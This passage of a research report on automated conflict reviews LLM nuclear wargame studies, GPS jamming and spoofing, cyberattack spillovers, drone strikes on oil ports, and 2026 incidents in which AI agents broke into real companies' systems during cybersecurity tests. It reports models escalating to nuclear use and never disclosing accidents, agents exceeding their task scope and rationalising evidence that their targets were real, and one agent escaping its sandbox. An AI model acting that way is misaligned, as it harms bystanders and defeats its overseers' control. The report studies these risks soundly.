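Payne reports that models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, but *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, a summary by his university, King's College London, says that models threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of them. The paper also reports that both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of games, which may explain the difference. The figure for use is probably somewhat too high, because it counts every action scored at 450 or more, but the actions at 850 and 950 are threats, and accidents pushed some actions up the scale.

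No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing badly. Models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but the most accommodating choice they made was to return to pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times, or about 7% of the time.

Threats seldom made an opponent back down. After nuclear-level actions, the other side de-escalated 25% of the time. Explicit conditional threats ("if you do this, we will do that") worked 27% of the time. The other 73% includes turns on which the opponent carried on as before, so it does not measure how often threats made things worse.

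How far a game escalated depended heavily on who was playing. Three games used the same scenario, in which allies were watching for signs of weakness:

| Players | Highest action score | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | 850 | 16 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude | 575 | 19 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | 125 | 40 turns |

Chance could explain some of this, since each pair played only one game. But the pattern resembles the two-rule model of escalation, in which an exchange may grow even if one side shows restraint. Claude climbed to 575 against GPT-5.2, which never went above 250 in this scenario.

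### What deadlines did

Nine of the games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and 12 had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns. Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 behave very differently. It lost all four open-ended games against other models but won six of eight games with deadlines. It reached 450 or more in only one of its six open-ended appearances, compared with all eight games with a deadline.

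The other two models changed much less. Claude's average action score rose from 187 to 198, and Gemini's fell from 183 to 180. The effect therefore comes mostly from GPT-5.2, and from a small number of games. If deadlines made no difference to its chances of winning, results at least this lopsided would still occur about 6% of the time.

A more serious problem is that the scenarios with deadlines were also more alarming. In one, the opponent was about to launch a nuclear attack, and in another it planned to overthrow the government. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

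Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, managed to separate them in a much simpler game. Two models repeatedly chose whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ended once either attacked. Attacking an opponent who did nothing was the best outcome, but mutual peace was better than mutual attack. Every version lasted at most ten rounds, and Chupilkin changed one thing at a time, running 80 games of each version:

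| Version | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players who do not know when the game will end | 65% |
| Same, but they know there are ten rounds | 100% |
| Same as the first, but with three players | 81% |
| Same as the first, but the two players can exchange messages | 42.5% |

Knowing the end date clearly mattered in Payne's games. GPT-5.2 seems to have escalated because it was about to lose, which may differ from the reason game theory gives. In the game theory argument, neither player has any future cooperation to protect in the last round, so both have a reason to attack. Each can work this out in advance, which also gives them a reason to attack in the round before, and so on back to the start.

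Real weapons can also face deadlines, such as when a drone is running low on battery or a missile launcher is about to be destroyed. It is unknown whether planning software would respond to such deadlines the way the models responded to the end of a game.

### How a limited strike became all-out war

In one game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini, the scenario said that the opponent wanted to overthrow the player's government. The crisis would end after 20 turns, and the instructions said that "all options must be considered". The last three turns went like this:

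1. **Turn 17:** GPT-5.2 announced that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward, and did so.
2. **Turn 18:** It announced a nuclear threat but carried out only a conventional attack.
3. **Turn 19:** It was behind on territory and had one more turn after this one. It chose several low-yield nuclear strikes on troops, supplies and artillery in the disputed area. It described the plan as "strictly limited to military targets".

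Gemini wrongly predicted an all-out conventional effort from GPT-5.2 on turn 19. It reasoned that GPT-5.2 often failed to do what it announced and that Gemini's much stronger nuclear forces would deter it, which was a sensible interpretation of the previous turn.

The accident rule then raised GPT-5.2's action by three steps, the maximum, from 725 to 1,000, which turned the limited strikes into an attack on the capital and population centres. The game ended immediately, before GPT-5.2 could explain or Gemini could respond.

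Payne suggests that GPT-5.2 had built a reputation for restraint and then exploited it, although he leaves open whether it meant to. The reasons he quotes from turn 19 concern the lost territory and the approaching deadline, and include no plan to deceive. GPT-5.2 deliberately escalated to nuclear strikes, but the destruction of the capital was accidental.

This was one of 46 accidents, which affected 18 of the 21 games. The instructions prompted models to consider telling the opponent about an accident, but none did. Some saw an advantage in looking unpredictable. The opponents interpreted the accidents as deliberate, which Payne compares to the common human error of blaming people's character for what circumstances caused. But a nuclear-level action had at most a 15% chance of triggering an accident, so opponents were usually right to assume that an action was deliberate. The models' failure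 to disclose accidents is more worrying, because only the side that had the accident knew about it.

### How much came from the rules

A LessWrong post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that accidents in the tournament could only make actions more extreme. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Accidents caused two of these wars, both involving GPT-5.2, and Gemini deliberately chose the third. Some footnotes in Payne's paper wrongly say that GPT-5.2 also chose all-out war, although the main text describes this correctly.

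The criticism is fair if the aim is to judge the models, but a rule that favours upward accidents is easier to defend for studying escalation, because an unintended missile launch is much more likely to start a crisis than a missile that fails to launch. Still, an accident rate of 5–15% is very high, and nobody knows how it compares with the risk in a real crisis.

The scoring is a bigger problem because a model that chose a lower action than its opponent generally lost territory, so conceding made defeat more likely. The scenarios also discouraged concessions, with warnings that backing down would lose the player its allies or encourage new challengers. It is therefore less surprising that the models never conceded.

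*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a simulated border dispute between two nuclear powers in which AI players behaved very differently when the rules changed. The two analysts, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, let the players write their own moves instead of choosing from a list. At first the players also set their own aims, and they found ways out of the crisis even after one side received additional tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, nuclear war followed.

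League and Dawson suggest that the goals in a game may cause the escalation, but they ran each version only a few times. They also cannot tell whether their players were calmer than Payne's because the players had no fixed goals or because they could write their own moves. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), which League and Dawson quote, Panda and Reddie offer another explanation: the texts that models learn from contain a great deal about threats and deterrence and relatively little about calming a crisis.

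If the goals are to blame, that is not very reassuring about military use, because an army would presumably give its planning system a goal too. "Settle the dispute on our terms" is a fairly ordinary one.

League and Dawson point out that every copy of a model has the same biases, so running the same game a thousand times measures those biases very precisely without revealing what caused them. Models can also repeat history instead of reasoning about the situation. In one set of Napoleonic wargames, the AI playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever else had happened. Cold War scenarios could have a similar problem, although Payne argues that this is unlikely to explain everything, because the models he tested differed so much.

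AI players also have nothing to lose. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy researcher, suggested in Tech Newsday's *AI war games show high rates of nuclear escalation* that models may not understand stakes as people do. Human players are not in danger either, but they can imagine what a nuclear war would do to their families. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a report on a NATO Arctic wargame, found that a model playing an enemy government could behave too rationally, neglecting leaders' psychology and political volatility.

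Payne did not have people play his game, so it is unknown how often people would have used nuclear weapons under the same rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

### The same model in different tests

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a much larger scale. Researchers from CSIS and Scale AI, one of the companies building Thunderforge, wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. They varied the country the model advised and the wording of the scenario, and asked eight models every question five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

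Of the 151 scenarios, 76 concerned escalation. In these, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack. Every model recommended a nuclear attack in fewer than 2% of its answers and a nuclear threat in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found almost the opposite when models made a single decision. Each model advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a game against a country without nuclear weapons. The leaders it advised expected to win, and a nuclear launch guaranteed victory with no risk of retaliation. Four of the nine models launched more than 80% of the time in every version of the scenario.

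GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies:

| Test | Situation | Result for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation, with no opponent responding | Nuclear attack in under 2% of answers |
| Payne, open-ended | Up to 40 turns against another model | Reached 450 or more in 1 of 6 games |
| Payne, with a deadline | 12 to 20 turns against another model | Reached 450 or more in 8 of 8 games |
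| Touchent | One final decision against an opponent that cannot retaliate | Nuclear launch in 93–100% of runs |

A fixed tendency of GPT-5.2 to be peaceful or aggressive would not easily explain these results. The situation and rules seem to matter at least as much as the model.

Part of the contrast arises because Jensen and colleagues count individual answers, whereas Payne's headline figures are for whole games, which averaged about 31 choices each. If each choice had an independent 10% chance of reaching 450 or more, 96% of games would reach that level at least once. Even a 2% chance per choice would produce it in 47% of games. The choices are not independent, however, because one side's nuclear strike changes what the other does next. According to the LessWrong post, even the most aggressive model in Payne's tournament reached this level in no more than 11% of its actions. A low rate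 per decision can therefore still be dangerous if two systems respond to each other many times.

Models in the benchmark also often contradicted themselves. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On average, models chose a nuclear threat or attack 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that this difference may partly reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine.

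The benchmark cannot show a feedback loop because nobody responded to a model's answer, and it included no human answers for comparison. The models also lacked options such as asking for more information or sending the opponent a private message.

Choosing individual targets is closer to what a weapon or its planning software does than the behaviour described above. Drinkall tested this in 90 simulated conflicts with three older models, all of which attacked some civilian targets. The average score for the civilian harm they were willing to accept rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the later ones.

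### Whether instructions can make models calmer

Elbaum and Panter reused the wargame by Rivera and colleagues to test some cheap ways of reducing escalation. They chose Mistral-7B, a small model with relatively little safety training, and started every simulation without a crisis. They ran each version ten times:

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
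| Add a summary of research on escalation | Under 1 point lower | 8% |
| Ask the model to weigh its goals against the risk of unwanted responses | 4.61 | 28% |
| Make its choices much less random | 3.33 | 48% |
| Ask it to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

The last change also eliminated nuclear actions, though the ten original simulations had included only about six in total. Elbaum and Panter argue that calls to restrict language models in national security are therefore premature.

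Elbaum and Panter's result shows that a badly configured model can exaggerate the danger. But the nations still escalated over the 14 days with the calming instruction, only more slowly. The same model also played all eight nations, and all eight received the instruction, whereas a government in a real conflict can change only its own system. Payne's open-ended games suggest that a government that calmed its own system could lose, because GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in them and lost every game against a different model. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the calmer nations achieved their objectives.

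The wording and language of a prompt can change a model's behaviour in unintended ways. In Touchent's test, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 40% of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese prompt. Telling it to write out all its analysis in English raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%, while an English prompt that told it to reason in Japanese produced a rate of 37%. A military that asked its system to explain its reasoning more fully could unknowingly make the system more aggressive.

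### What removing human judgement would change

Most of these experiments have no human players for comparison, so they cannot measure how much more likely war becomes when people leave the decision process. They do show that language models can provide some of the restraint that comes from human hesitation, but not reliably.

A model can recognise the danger of escalation and still escalate. In a game against Gemini, Claude identified the possibility that each side was mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and it de-escalated. In a game against a copy of itself, it identified an "extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" but still chose a large nuclear campaign, citing the risk that backing down would encourage its rivals. People also escalate when they recognise the danger, but fear may restrain them more than a written warning restrains a model.

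The models also seemed to have a firebreak, but in a different place from the one governments have kept between conventional and nuclear weapons since 1945. They moved from conventional weapons to limited nuclear strikes fairly readily, but they treated all-out nuclear war as different in kind and almost never chose it. If one government relied on people and the other on such a model, each could misjudge which step the other would refuse to take.

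Communication could replace part of what people do in a crisis. In Chupilkin's experiment, messages reduced the share of games that ended in war, even though the players could break their promises. But the players have to choose to send the right message. A leader whose forces had fired by mistake would have a strong reason to tell the other side, whereas Payne's models never disclosed an accident.

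No government is known to be planning to let a language model decide on nuclear war, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will remain in control of that decision. These models are more likely to influence a crisis by giving advice. A commander who asked for one recommendation would not see that the same model might have given a different one a minute later. Staff could ask several times and compare the answers, but they would not have time to do this in an exchange with two-second cycles.

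## Effects on computer networks and navigation signals

A fight between two automated forces can disrupt civilian life far away even if it never escalates. Weapons use many of the same satellites, software, networks and radio frequencies as civilians, so an attack on one of these can also affect the civilians who rely on it. A drone and an airliner may use the same satellites to determine their positions, and an army's messages may pass through the same satellite service as data from a wind farm.

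The effects on navigation signals are well measured, but the measurements come from wars run by people rather than AI systems. The evidence on computer networks is more limited, consisting mainly of two Russian cyberattacks and some tests in which AI agents strayed into real companies' systems.

### How jamming and spoofing work

A navigation satellite continuously broadcasts its position and the exact time. A receiver uses each signal's travel time to calculate its distance from the satellite, and it needs signals from at least four satellites to find its own position and the time. A timing error of a millionth of a second shifts the calculated distance by about 300 metres. The signals are very weak when they reach the ground, according to *Satellite navigation service interferences in Finland* (2024), a regularly updated overview by Traficom, the Finnish transport and communications regulator.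 A stronger signal on the same frequency can therefore easily jam them.

Spoofing means sending a false signal so that a receiver computes a wrong position or time. The receiver does its usual calculation with false timings and may give no warning. A crew may then steer by the wrong position if it looks plausible, whereas they would know to navigate some other way if they had lost their position entirely.

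A defender may try to protect a refinery from GPS-guided drones by jamming, which makes them lose their way, or by spoofing, which leads them somewhere else. Spoofing seems to have occasionally sent drones into a NATO country. Both methods also interfere with any other receiver within range that uses the same frequency. Traficom says that this kind of jamming can affect aircraft, and ships on the open sea, up to several hundred kilometres away. On open ground it reaches only dozens of kilometres.

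Much of the difference comes from the curvature of the Earth. An airliner at an altitude of 10 km has a line of sight to ground transmitters up to about 360 km away, while a car at that distance is far below the horizon. Aircraft can therefore lose their signal in places where people on the ground notice nothing.

Jamming satellite signals would not divert some newer drones, but it would still affect airliners. The Molniya drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia carried stored images of the terrain, and a drone that navigates by camera does not need satellites. A defender who cannot tell which kind of drone is coming has good reason to keep the jammer on anyway.

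### Disruption in the Baltic

Sweden and five neighbouring countries reported that Russian jamming and spoofing disrupted nearly 123,000 flights by 365 airlines between January and April 2025, according to GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming*. In April, interference affected more than 27% of flights in the region, and more than 40% in some areas. The countries traced the signals to Kaliningrad, St Petersburg, Smolensk and Rostov.

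Figures for satellite navigation interference vary widely. Estonia's regulator said in August 2025 that 85% of flights in the country experienced disruption, according to Seputyte, Tammik and Eglitis (2025) of Bloomberg. DailyMare's *Satellite navigation interference, intercepts and the shadow fleet* (2026) reports that two monitoring stations run by a Polish company detected interference for only 11.39% of June 2026, or about 82 hours. The two figures are compatible because a flight may count as disrupted if it loses the signal once, and it can pick up distant transmitters that a station on the ground cannot.

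It is also hard to say whether the problem is getting worse. Traficom received this many reports of GPS interference with aircraft:

| Year | Reports |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 61 |
| 2023 | 236 |
| 2024 | 2,800 |
| 2025 | 1,704 |
| January to April 2026 | 940 |

The drop in reports in 2025 is misleading, because the regulator stopped asking for a report of every incident in May 2024, when interference had become so common. If reports continued at the early 2026 rate, the year would end at about 2,800, which matches 2024 even though the criteria for reporting are now stricter. Interference in Finland has therefore probably worsened. In Latvia, specialists cautiously noted an improvement by May 2026, though incidents were still far above the level before 2022 (BB.lv's *Latvia Reports Hundreds of GPS Interferences in the Sky* (2026)).

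The consequences have been mild so far. Aircraft have other navigation systems, and airports have ground-based landing aids that do not need GPS. The main effects are extra work and confusion. Franklin (2026), in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing*, a briefing on the website of the EU's aviation safety agency, explains that a crew may not know at first whether a fault is confined to its own aircraft or affects the whole area. Interference can also disrupt the system that warns pilots about terrain. None of this makes an aircraft uncontrollable, but it could matter a great deal in bad weather and crowded airspace, where small problems can combine in the way Perrow described.

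Nobody has established how much of the Baltic interference is meant to defend against Ukrainian drones and how much is meant to bother NATO countries. Pilots have the same problem either way, but the difference matters for predicting the effects of a drone war, because only defensive jamming would increase automatically with the number of attacking drones.

### Disruption in the Gulf

Interference in the Gulf has risen and fallen more visibly with the fighting. On 16 June 2025, while Israel and Iran were firing missiles at each other, UKMTO (2025), a British naval office that warns merchant ships of danger, reported increasing interference around the Strait of Hormuz. Windward, a company that sells ship-tracking data, counted an average of 972 affected ships a day between 15 and 18 June.

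The numbers were higher in the war that began on 28 February 2026. Windward counted more than 1,100 affected ships in one 24-hour period near the start, and its *GPS Jamming Rises 55% in a Week in the Middle East Gulf* reports more than 1,650 on 7 March. JMIC (2026), a naval information centre for merchant shipping, mentioned only "several hundred vessels" in an official advisory of 16 March. But JMIC counted only larger ships that appeared to exceed 30 knots, so it would have missed ships whose false positions looked believable.

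Many of the false positions were implausible. In May 2026, about 120 ships appeared in a circle about an hour's drive inland from Abu Dhabi, apparently moving at nearly 50 knots, according to Insurance Journal's *Ships' Signals Go Haywire as Hormuz Strait Tensions Escalate* (2026). These ships were more likely receiving a false signal than just losing the real one, because a receiver without a signal would normally show no position. Reports tend to call all such interference jamming.

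At sea, one ship's false position can also mislead other ships, because large ships broadcast their positions to everyone nearby through an automatic identification system (AIS). UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *The Race to Cross the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) describes the result as "just chaos on your electronic chart display". A crew whose own receiver works may still see false ships on its chart and miss real ones nearby. False tracks are harder to dismiss when they look plausible than when they put a ship at an airport. Schuler's *Electronic Fog of War* (2026) reports that in March some ships appeared to be sailing in straight lines towards the strait when they were not.

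Harm from signal interference is difficult to establish. On 17 June 2025, the oil tankers Front Eagle and Adalynn collided off the United Arab Emirates and caught fire. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference in Ship Collision, Fires, Grounding* notes that there was active interference in the area and that the ships' AIS tracks show them turning towards each other. The UAE's energy ministry thought the likely cause was a navigational misjudgement by one ship and drew no link to the interference (Reuters' *Navigational error caused tanker collision near Hormuz, UAE says*). Both could have contributed, since a wrong position can lead to a misjudgement. But the AIS tracks are weak evidence, because the interference was corrupting AIS data.

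Attacks on ships are a much more obvious reason for the collapse in traffic through the strait than interference, which the UT Austin page seems to blame. JMIC recorded three cargo ships on 15 March, compared with a usual daily total of about 138 vessels. It also listed at least 20 incidents since the start of the month, most of them attacks on ships.

### How two cyberattacks reached third parties

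Radio interference affects bystanders within range, but a cyberattack can reach bystanders at any distance if they use the same software as the target or belong to the same network.

#### NotPetya, 2017

On 27 June 2017, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a program designed to paralyse the computers of Ukrainian banks, companies and government bodies. It started in accounting software that Ukraine required businesses to use for tax reporting. Foreign companies' Ukrainian subsidiaries had this software too, and the program spread from them through the parent companies' networks. *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021), a post on the New York Federal Reserve's blog Liberty Street Economics, puts the total damage at an estimated $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk came to a halt, causing chaos at ports around the world, and the drug company Merck could not supply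 vaccines to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

The program also reached Heritage Valley, a group of hospitals and clinics in Pennsylvania. Heritage Valley lost the use of its most important medical systems for about a week and its administrative systems for almost a month, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive Malware* (2020). A FedEx subsidiary, a large drug company and Heritage Valley together lost nearly $1 billion.

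The profitability of companies that the program never infected also fell, by 1.3 percentage points compared with similar firms, because their suppliers had stopped working. Customers with few alternative suppliers suffered most. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2023) calculated in *Pirates without borders* that such knock-on effects amplified the initial drop in profits fourfold.

#### KA-SAT, 2022

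About an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, hackers attacked KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. American, EU and British officials said the hackers worked for the Russian government (MIT Technology Review, *Russia hacked an American satellite company one hour before the Ukraine invasion*, 2022). The hackers got into the system that manages customers' modems and sent commands that stopped the modems from connecting. According to Viasat, the attack affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe.

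Accounts differ on how the attack affected Ukraine's armed forces. MIT Technology Review reports an immediate and significant loss of military communication, while Viasat says the attack did not affect the government users it managed directly. Both can be true if military units were using the ordinary consumer service. CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, a case summary from a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre, supports this explanation by listing military and other government agencies among the users of the disabled modems.

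The best-known spillover was to 5,800 wind turbines made by the German company Enercon, with a total capacity of about 11 gigawatts. CCDCOE places them all in Germany, but Enercon, in a statement reproduced by Evwind, said they were in central Europe. The company could no longer monitor or control them remotely as normal. They continued to generate electricity in automatic mode, and Germany's cybersecurity agency expected no effect on grid stability, according to Euronews (2022). The turbines kept running only because their designers had not made them depend on the satellite link. Enercon had to replace hardware in the turbines to reconnect them, so it took almost eight weeks, until 19 April, to get more than 95% back online (Modern Power Systems' *Enercon turbines disrupted by satellite cyber attack* (2022)).

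The two attacks may differ in how far the spillover was intended. Liberty Street Economics describes NotPetya's spread beyond Ukraine as inadvertent, while Denmark's government judged that Russia was aware of the KA-SAT attack's effects outside Ukraine, according to the Danish Ministry of Defence. In both cases, people decided to attack and chose when. The attacks are good evidence of how an attack's effects spread, but not of how two automated systems would respond to each other.

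#### Hitting back at the wrong machine

An automated defence that struck back could harm third parties by attacking the wrong computer, because attackers often work through machines that belong to someone else. In the KA-SAT attack, some of the first hostile traffic came from customers' modems inside Ukraine. Staff worked to force these modems off the network. A program set to disable the source of an attack would have targeted equipment in the country under attack.

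There is no well-documented case of an automated counterattack hitting a bystander like this. The danger is plausible, but it depends on whether governments ever let software counterattack without human approval. The closest evidence on whether an AI agent would pick the right machine comes from tests that went wrong in 2026.

### AI agents that left the test

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google each confirmed that an AI model had broken into real organisations' systems during a cybersecurity test. In each case, the developer or a testing firm called Irregular gave the model a fictional target in a supposedly closed environment that someone had mistakenly left connected to the internet. In OpenAI's case, the agent found its own way out by exploiting an unknown flaw (Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026)).

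The Anthropic and Google cases are the most informative about how models treated the limits of their task. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026) give these details:

| Model | How it reached outsiders | What it did about signs that they were real |
|---|---|---|
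| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company had the same name as the fictional target | Recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published malicious code in a public software library, and 15 outside systems ran it | Considered that this might be the real internet, then decided it was a simulation |
| An internal Anthropic research model | It could not reach its target and looked for others | Eventually concluded that the system was real and stopped |
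| Google's Gemini | A real business had the same name as the fictional target | Stopped in all three companies' systems, according to Google |

Google said that Gemini had "acted appropriately". Critics called the intrusions a serious failure of containment, and the criticism has some merit, since Gemini got into three companies' systems before it stopped.

The Mythos 5 case resembles NotPetya on a small scale. The model released code into a shared library, and a security company's scanner downloaded and ran it, which gave the model access to the company's systems. The model had not targeted the company and had no information that it existed.

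#### Did the models understand where the limits were?

Anthropic at first said the models had reasonably mistaken real systems for part of the simulation, because it had told them that they had no internet access and had not told them which systems they were allowed to attack. In September, Anthropic (2026) withdrew much of this explanation. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and were reckless in pursuing the task.

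The company's experiments support the harsher view, at least for Mythos 5. Researchers reran the model from points in the original test, with clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions did not change much, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Even the research model may have stopped by chance, because it kept attacking in most of its reruns.

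Opus 4.7, by contrast, knew that its target was real but hardly ever questioned whether it had permission to attack. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often, so clear limits would probably prevent some of these mistakes. A military would presumably write clearer instructions than those in these tests, but its enemy would have strong reason to obscure those limits, for example by placing military systems on a civilian company's servers.

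These cases show that a model can be good at breaking into systems but much worse at judging which ones its task covers. They do not show how often this would happen. Anthropic found only seven such runs in about 481 million transcripts, but few of those transcripts would have come from a test with the same setup mistake. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

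Each Claude run took between 10 and 34 hours, slow enough to leave plenty of time to intervene, but nobody was watching closely enough. Anthropic did not discover any of the incidents until months after the earliest one, and the two organisations it initially reached had not noticed anything.

### Would a physical fight spread to networks by itself?

Whether it would depends on which effect is meant:

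| Link | Automatic or human? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a jammer aimed at drones to aircraft and ships | Automatic while the transmitter is on | Traficom's explanation, and widespread interference near two wars |
| From one ship's false position to other ships' screens | Automatic | The Gulf in 2026 |
| From an attack on a shared network to its civilian users | Automatic once the attack starts | KA-SAT |
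| From malicious code to companies outside the target country | Automatic once someone releases it | NotPetya |
| From an AI agent's attack to the wrong organisation | Automatic once the agent starts | The tests in 2026 |
| From a physical clash to a cyberattack | A human decision | NotPetya and KA-SAT, which people launched |
| From a cyberattack to an automated counterattack | Automatic only if someone has authorised it in advance | No documented case |

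A fight between drones would almost certainly interfere with navigation, even if nobody decided to extend the conflict. An air-defence system could switch on its jammers by itself. But the disruption would last only as long as the jamming. If the machines fought for 34 seconds and the jammers then switched off, an airliner with working backups would have little trouble. The interference events that the Polish stations recorded in June 2026 lasted nearly six hours on average. Most of the harm to civil navigation therefore comes from long jamming campaigns, which people have time to reconsider.

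A physical fight is much less likely to spread into cyberattacks by itself. An interceptor drone cannot attack a satellite company's network. Someone has to find a way into the network beforehand, prepare the attack and decide when to use it. The timing of the KA-SAT attack suggests that Russia had planned it as part of the invasion. Kreps and Schneider found a reluctance to answer cyberattacks with force, which may also slow the spread from cyberattacks to physical fighting.

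This barrier is a choice that governments could reverse. A military could prepare cyberattacks in peacetime and let its planning software launch them once fighting began. People would then make the decision months before the clash, without knowing what it would look like. Their decision would also be harder to undo than a decision to jam. An operator can switch off a transmitter, but NotPetya encrypted computers so thoroughly that not even the hackers could restore them, according to Lawfare.

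False navigation signals can also cause weapons to attack the wrong ships. In March 2026, JMIC advised merchant ships in the eastern Mediterranean to stay 30 nautical miles away from naval vessels because of the high risk of misidentification. A naval crew can check a suspicious AIS track by radar or by sight. An autonomous weapon ordered to attack any ship that crosses a line might sink one that never crossed it, if the weapon relied on AIS or if spoofing had given it a false position for itself.

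## Effects on trade, energy and financial markets

Fighting can cause economic losses far away by destroying things people rely on, making shipping dangerous, or producing news that moves prices. Much of the recent evidence comes from Ukraine's strikes on Russian oil ports and the war between the United States, Israel and Iran that began on 28 February 2026. People started both wars and chose the main targets, so most of the losses would have happened without automation.

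### Strikes on oil ports

Primorsk and Ust-Luga, two Russian ports on the Baltic, can together load 1.7 million barrels of oil a day, according to The Maritime Executive's *Ukrainian Drone Strike Hits Russian Oil Port of Ust-Luga* (2026). On the night of 22–23 March 2026, Ukrainian drones set fire to storage at Primorsk. Two nights later they hit Ust-Luga, about 1,000 km from Ukraine. The fires kept tankers from docking, so loading there stopped completely, according to *Ukrainian attacks on Russia's oil export infrastructure* (2026), an analysis by the Warsaw think tank OSW.

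The measured drop in exports depends on the area and period. Baltic ports shipped 80% less oil and fuel in the week from 23 March than in the week before, according to OSW. Crude loadings at all Russian ports fell by 43% in roughly the same week, according to Bloomberg figures in The Moscow Times (2026). From 25 March to 11 April, Russian ports shipped an average of 3.5 million barrels of oil and fuel a day, a third less than earlier in the year (Vakulenko's Carnegie Endowment commentary *What’s Having More Impact on Russian Oil Export Revenues* (2026)). Reuters estimated that 40% of Russia's oil export capacity was out of action, but this included a pipeline through Ukraine that had been shut since January (The Moscow Times' *Ukrainian Drone Strikes Halt at Least 40% of Russia’s Oil Export Capacity* (2026)).

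Most of this oil was delayed rather than lost. Vakulenko puts the shortfall at about 30 million barrels, or 4.2 million tonnes. Even if every damaged tank was full, the fires destroyed at most 0.55 million tonnes, about 13% of that. The rest probably went into storage. Ust-Luga resumed loading crude onto a tanker on 4 April, according to Fortune's *Russia's key Baltic port resumes crude loading after attacks* (2026).

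Russian exporters also earned more than before the Iran war even though they shipped less, because that war had pushed up the oil price. By Vakulenko's estimate, their revenue in the two weeks after 23 March was 17% lower than in the previous two weeks but 62% higher than in late February. *April 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (Wickenden and Levi, 2026) found a similar pattern for the whole of April. Russia taxes oil when companies extract it, so the government may have gained from the strikes as long as production continued.

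Repeated strikes did more lasting damage. In August, the Black Sea port of Novorossiysk loaded no oil for nine consecutive days, and Russia's exports of refined fuels fell to a record low, according to Wickenden and Levi's analysis for August 2026. Russia began importing fuel from South Korea and India. Its daily revenue from fossil fuel exports was 18% lower than in April, although price changes also affect that figure. Drones hit Ust-Luga again on 11 November and injured three workers, as Vivdych (2026) reported in *Drones hit Ust-Luga port near NATO’s border*.

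Drone attacks on a single Saudi pipeline may have delayed even more oil, about 50 million barrels. After Iran restricted traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, Saudi Arabia sent around 4 million barrels a day, about 4% of world supply, through the pipeline to the Red Sea instead. It shut the pipeline on 11 September after the attacks, which it said came from Iraq. Thirteen days later, tankers had not resumed loading at the port of Yanbu, according to MarineLink's *Oil Tanker Insurance Triples Amidst Global Shipping Tensions* (2026), a Reuters report.

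#### What software added

An oil terminal doesn't move, so a drone can hit one by flying to fixed coordinates, as a basic Shahed does. People chose the targets and did much of the planning. Ukrainian planners spent more than a week plotting a route around air defences before a strike on Russia's largest refinery, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine's $55,000 plywood drone flew 2,500 km*.

Software probably contributed most by helping drones navigate despite jamming and spoofing. Ukraine's long-range Liutyi drone reportedly uses AI for this (Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine flew drones almost to the Urals* (2026)). Ukraine's defence ministry also describes software that plans routes less exposed to air defences, but it is part of a programme for targets up to 200 km behind the front line (Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026)), and the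 Baltic ports are much farther away. Ukrainian officials blamed Russian interference when drones strayed into Baltic states, so navigation software evidently didn't solve the problem.

Vakulenko, OSW, and Wickenden and Levi all measure the strikes' effect on exports, but none isolates automation's contribution. That would require knowing how many drones reached the ports with and without the software, which Ukraine has good reason to keep secret. If better navigation doubled the share that arrived, it could account for about half of the hits.

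The fires would have stopped the tankers just as effectively if a pilot had dropped the bombs, but Ukraine could hardly have sent crewed bombers that deep into Russia repeatedly. The campaign was possible because the drones were cheap and uncrewed, and a drone can be both without selecting its own targets.

### War-risk insurance

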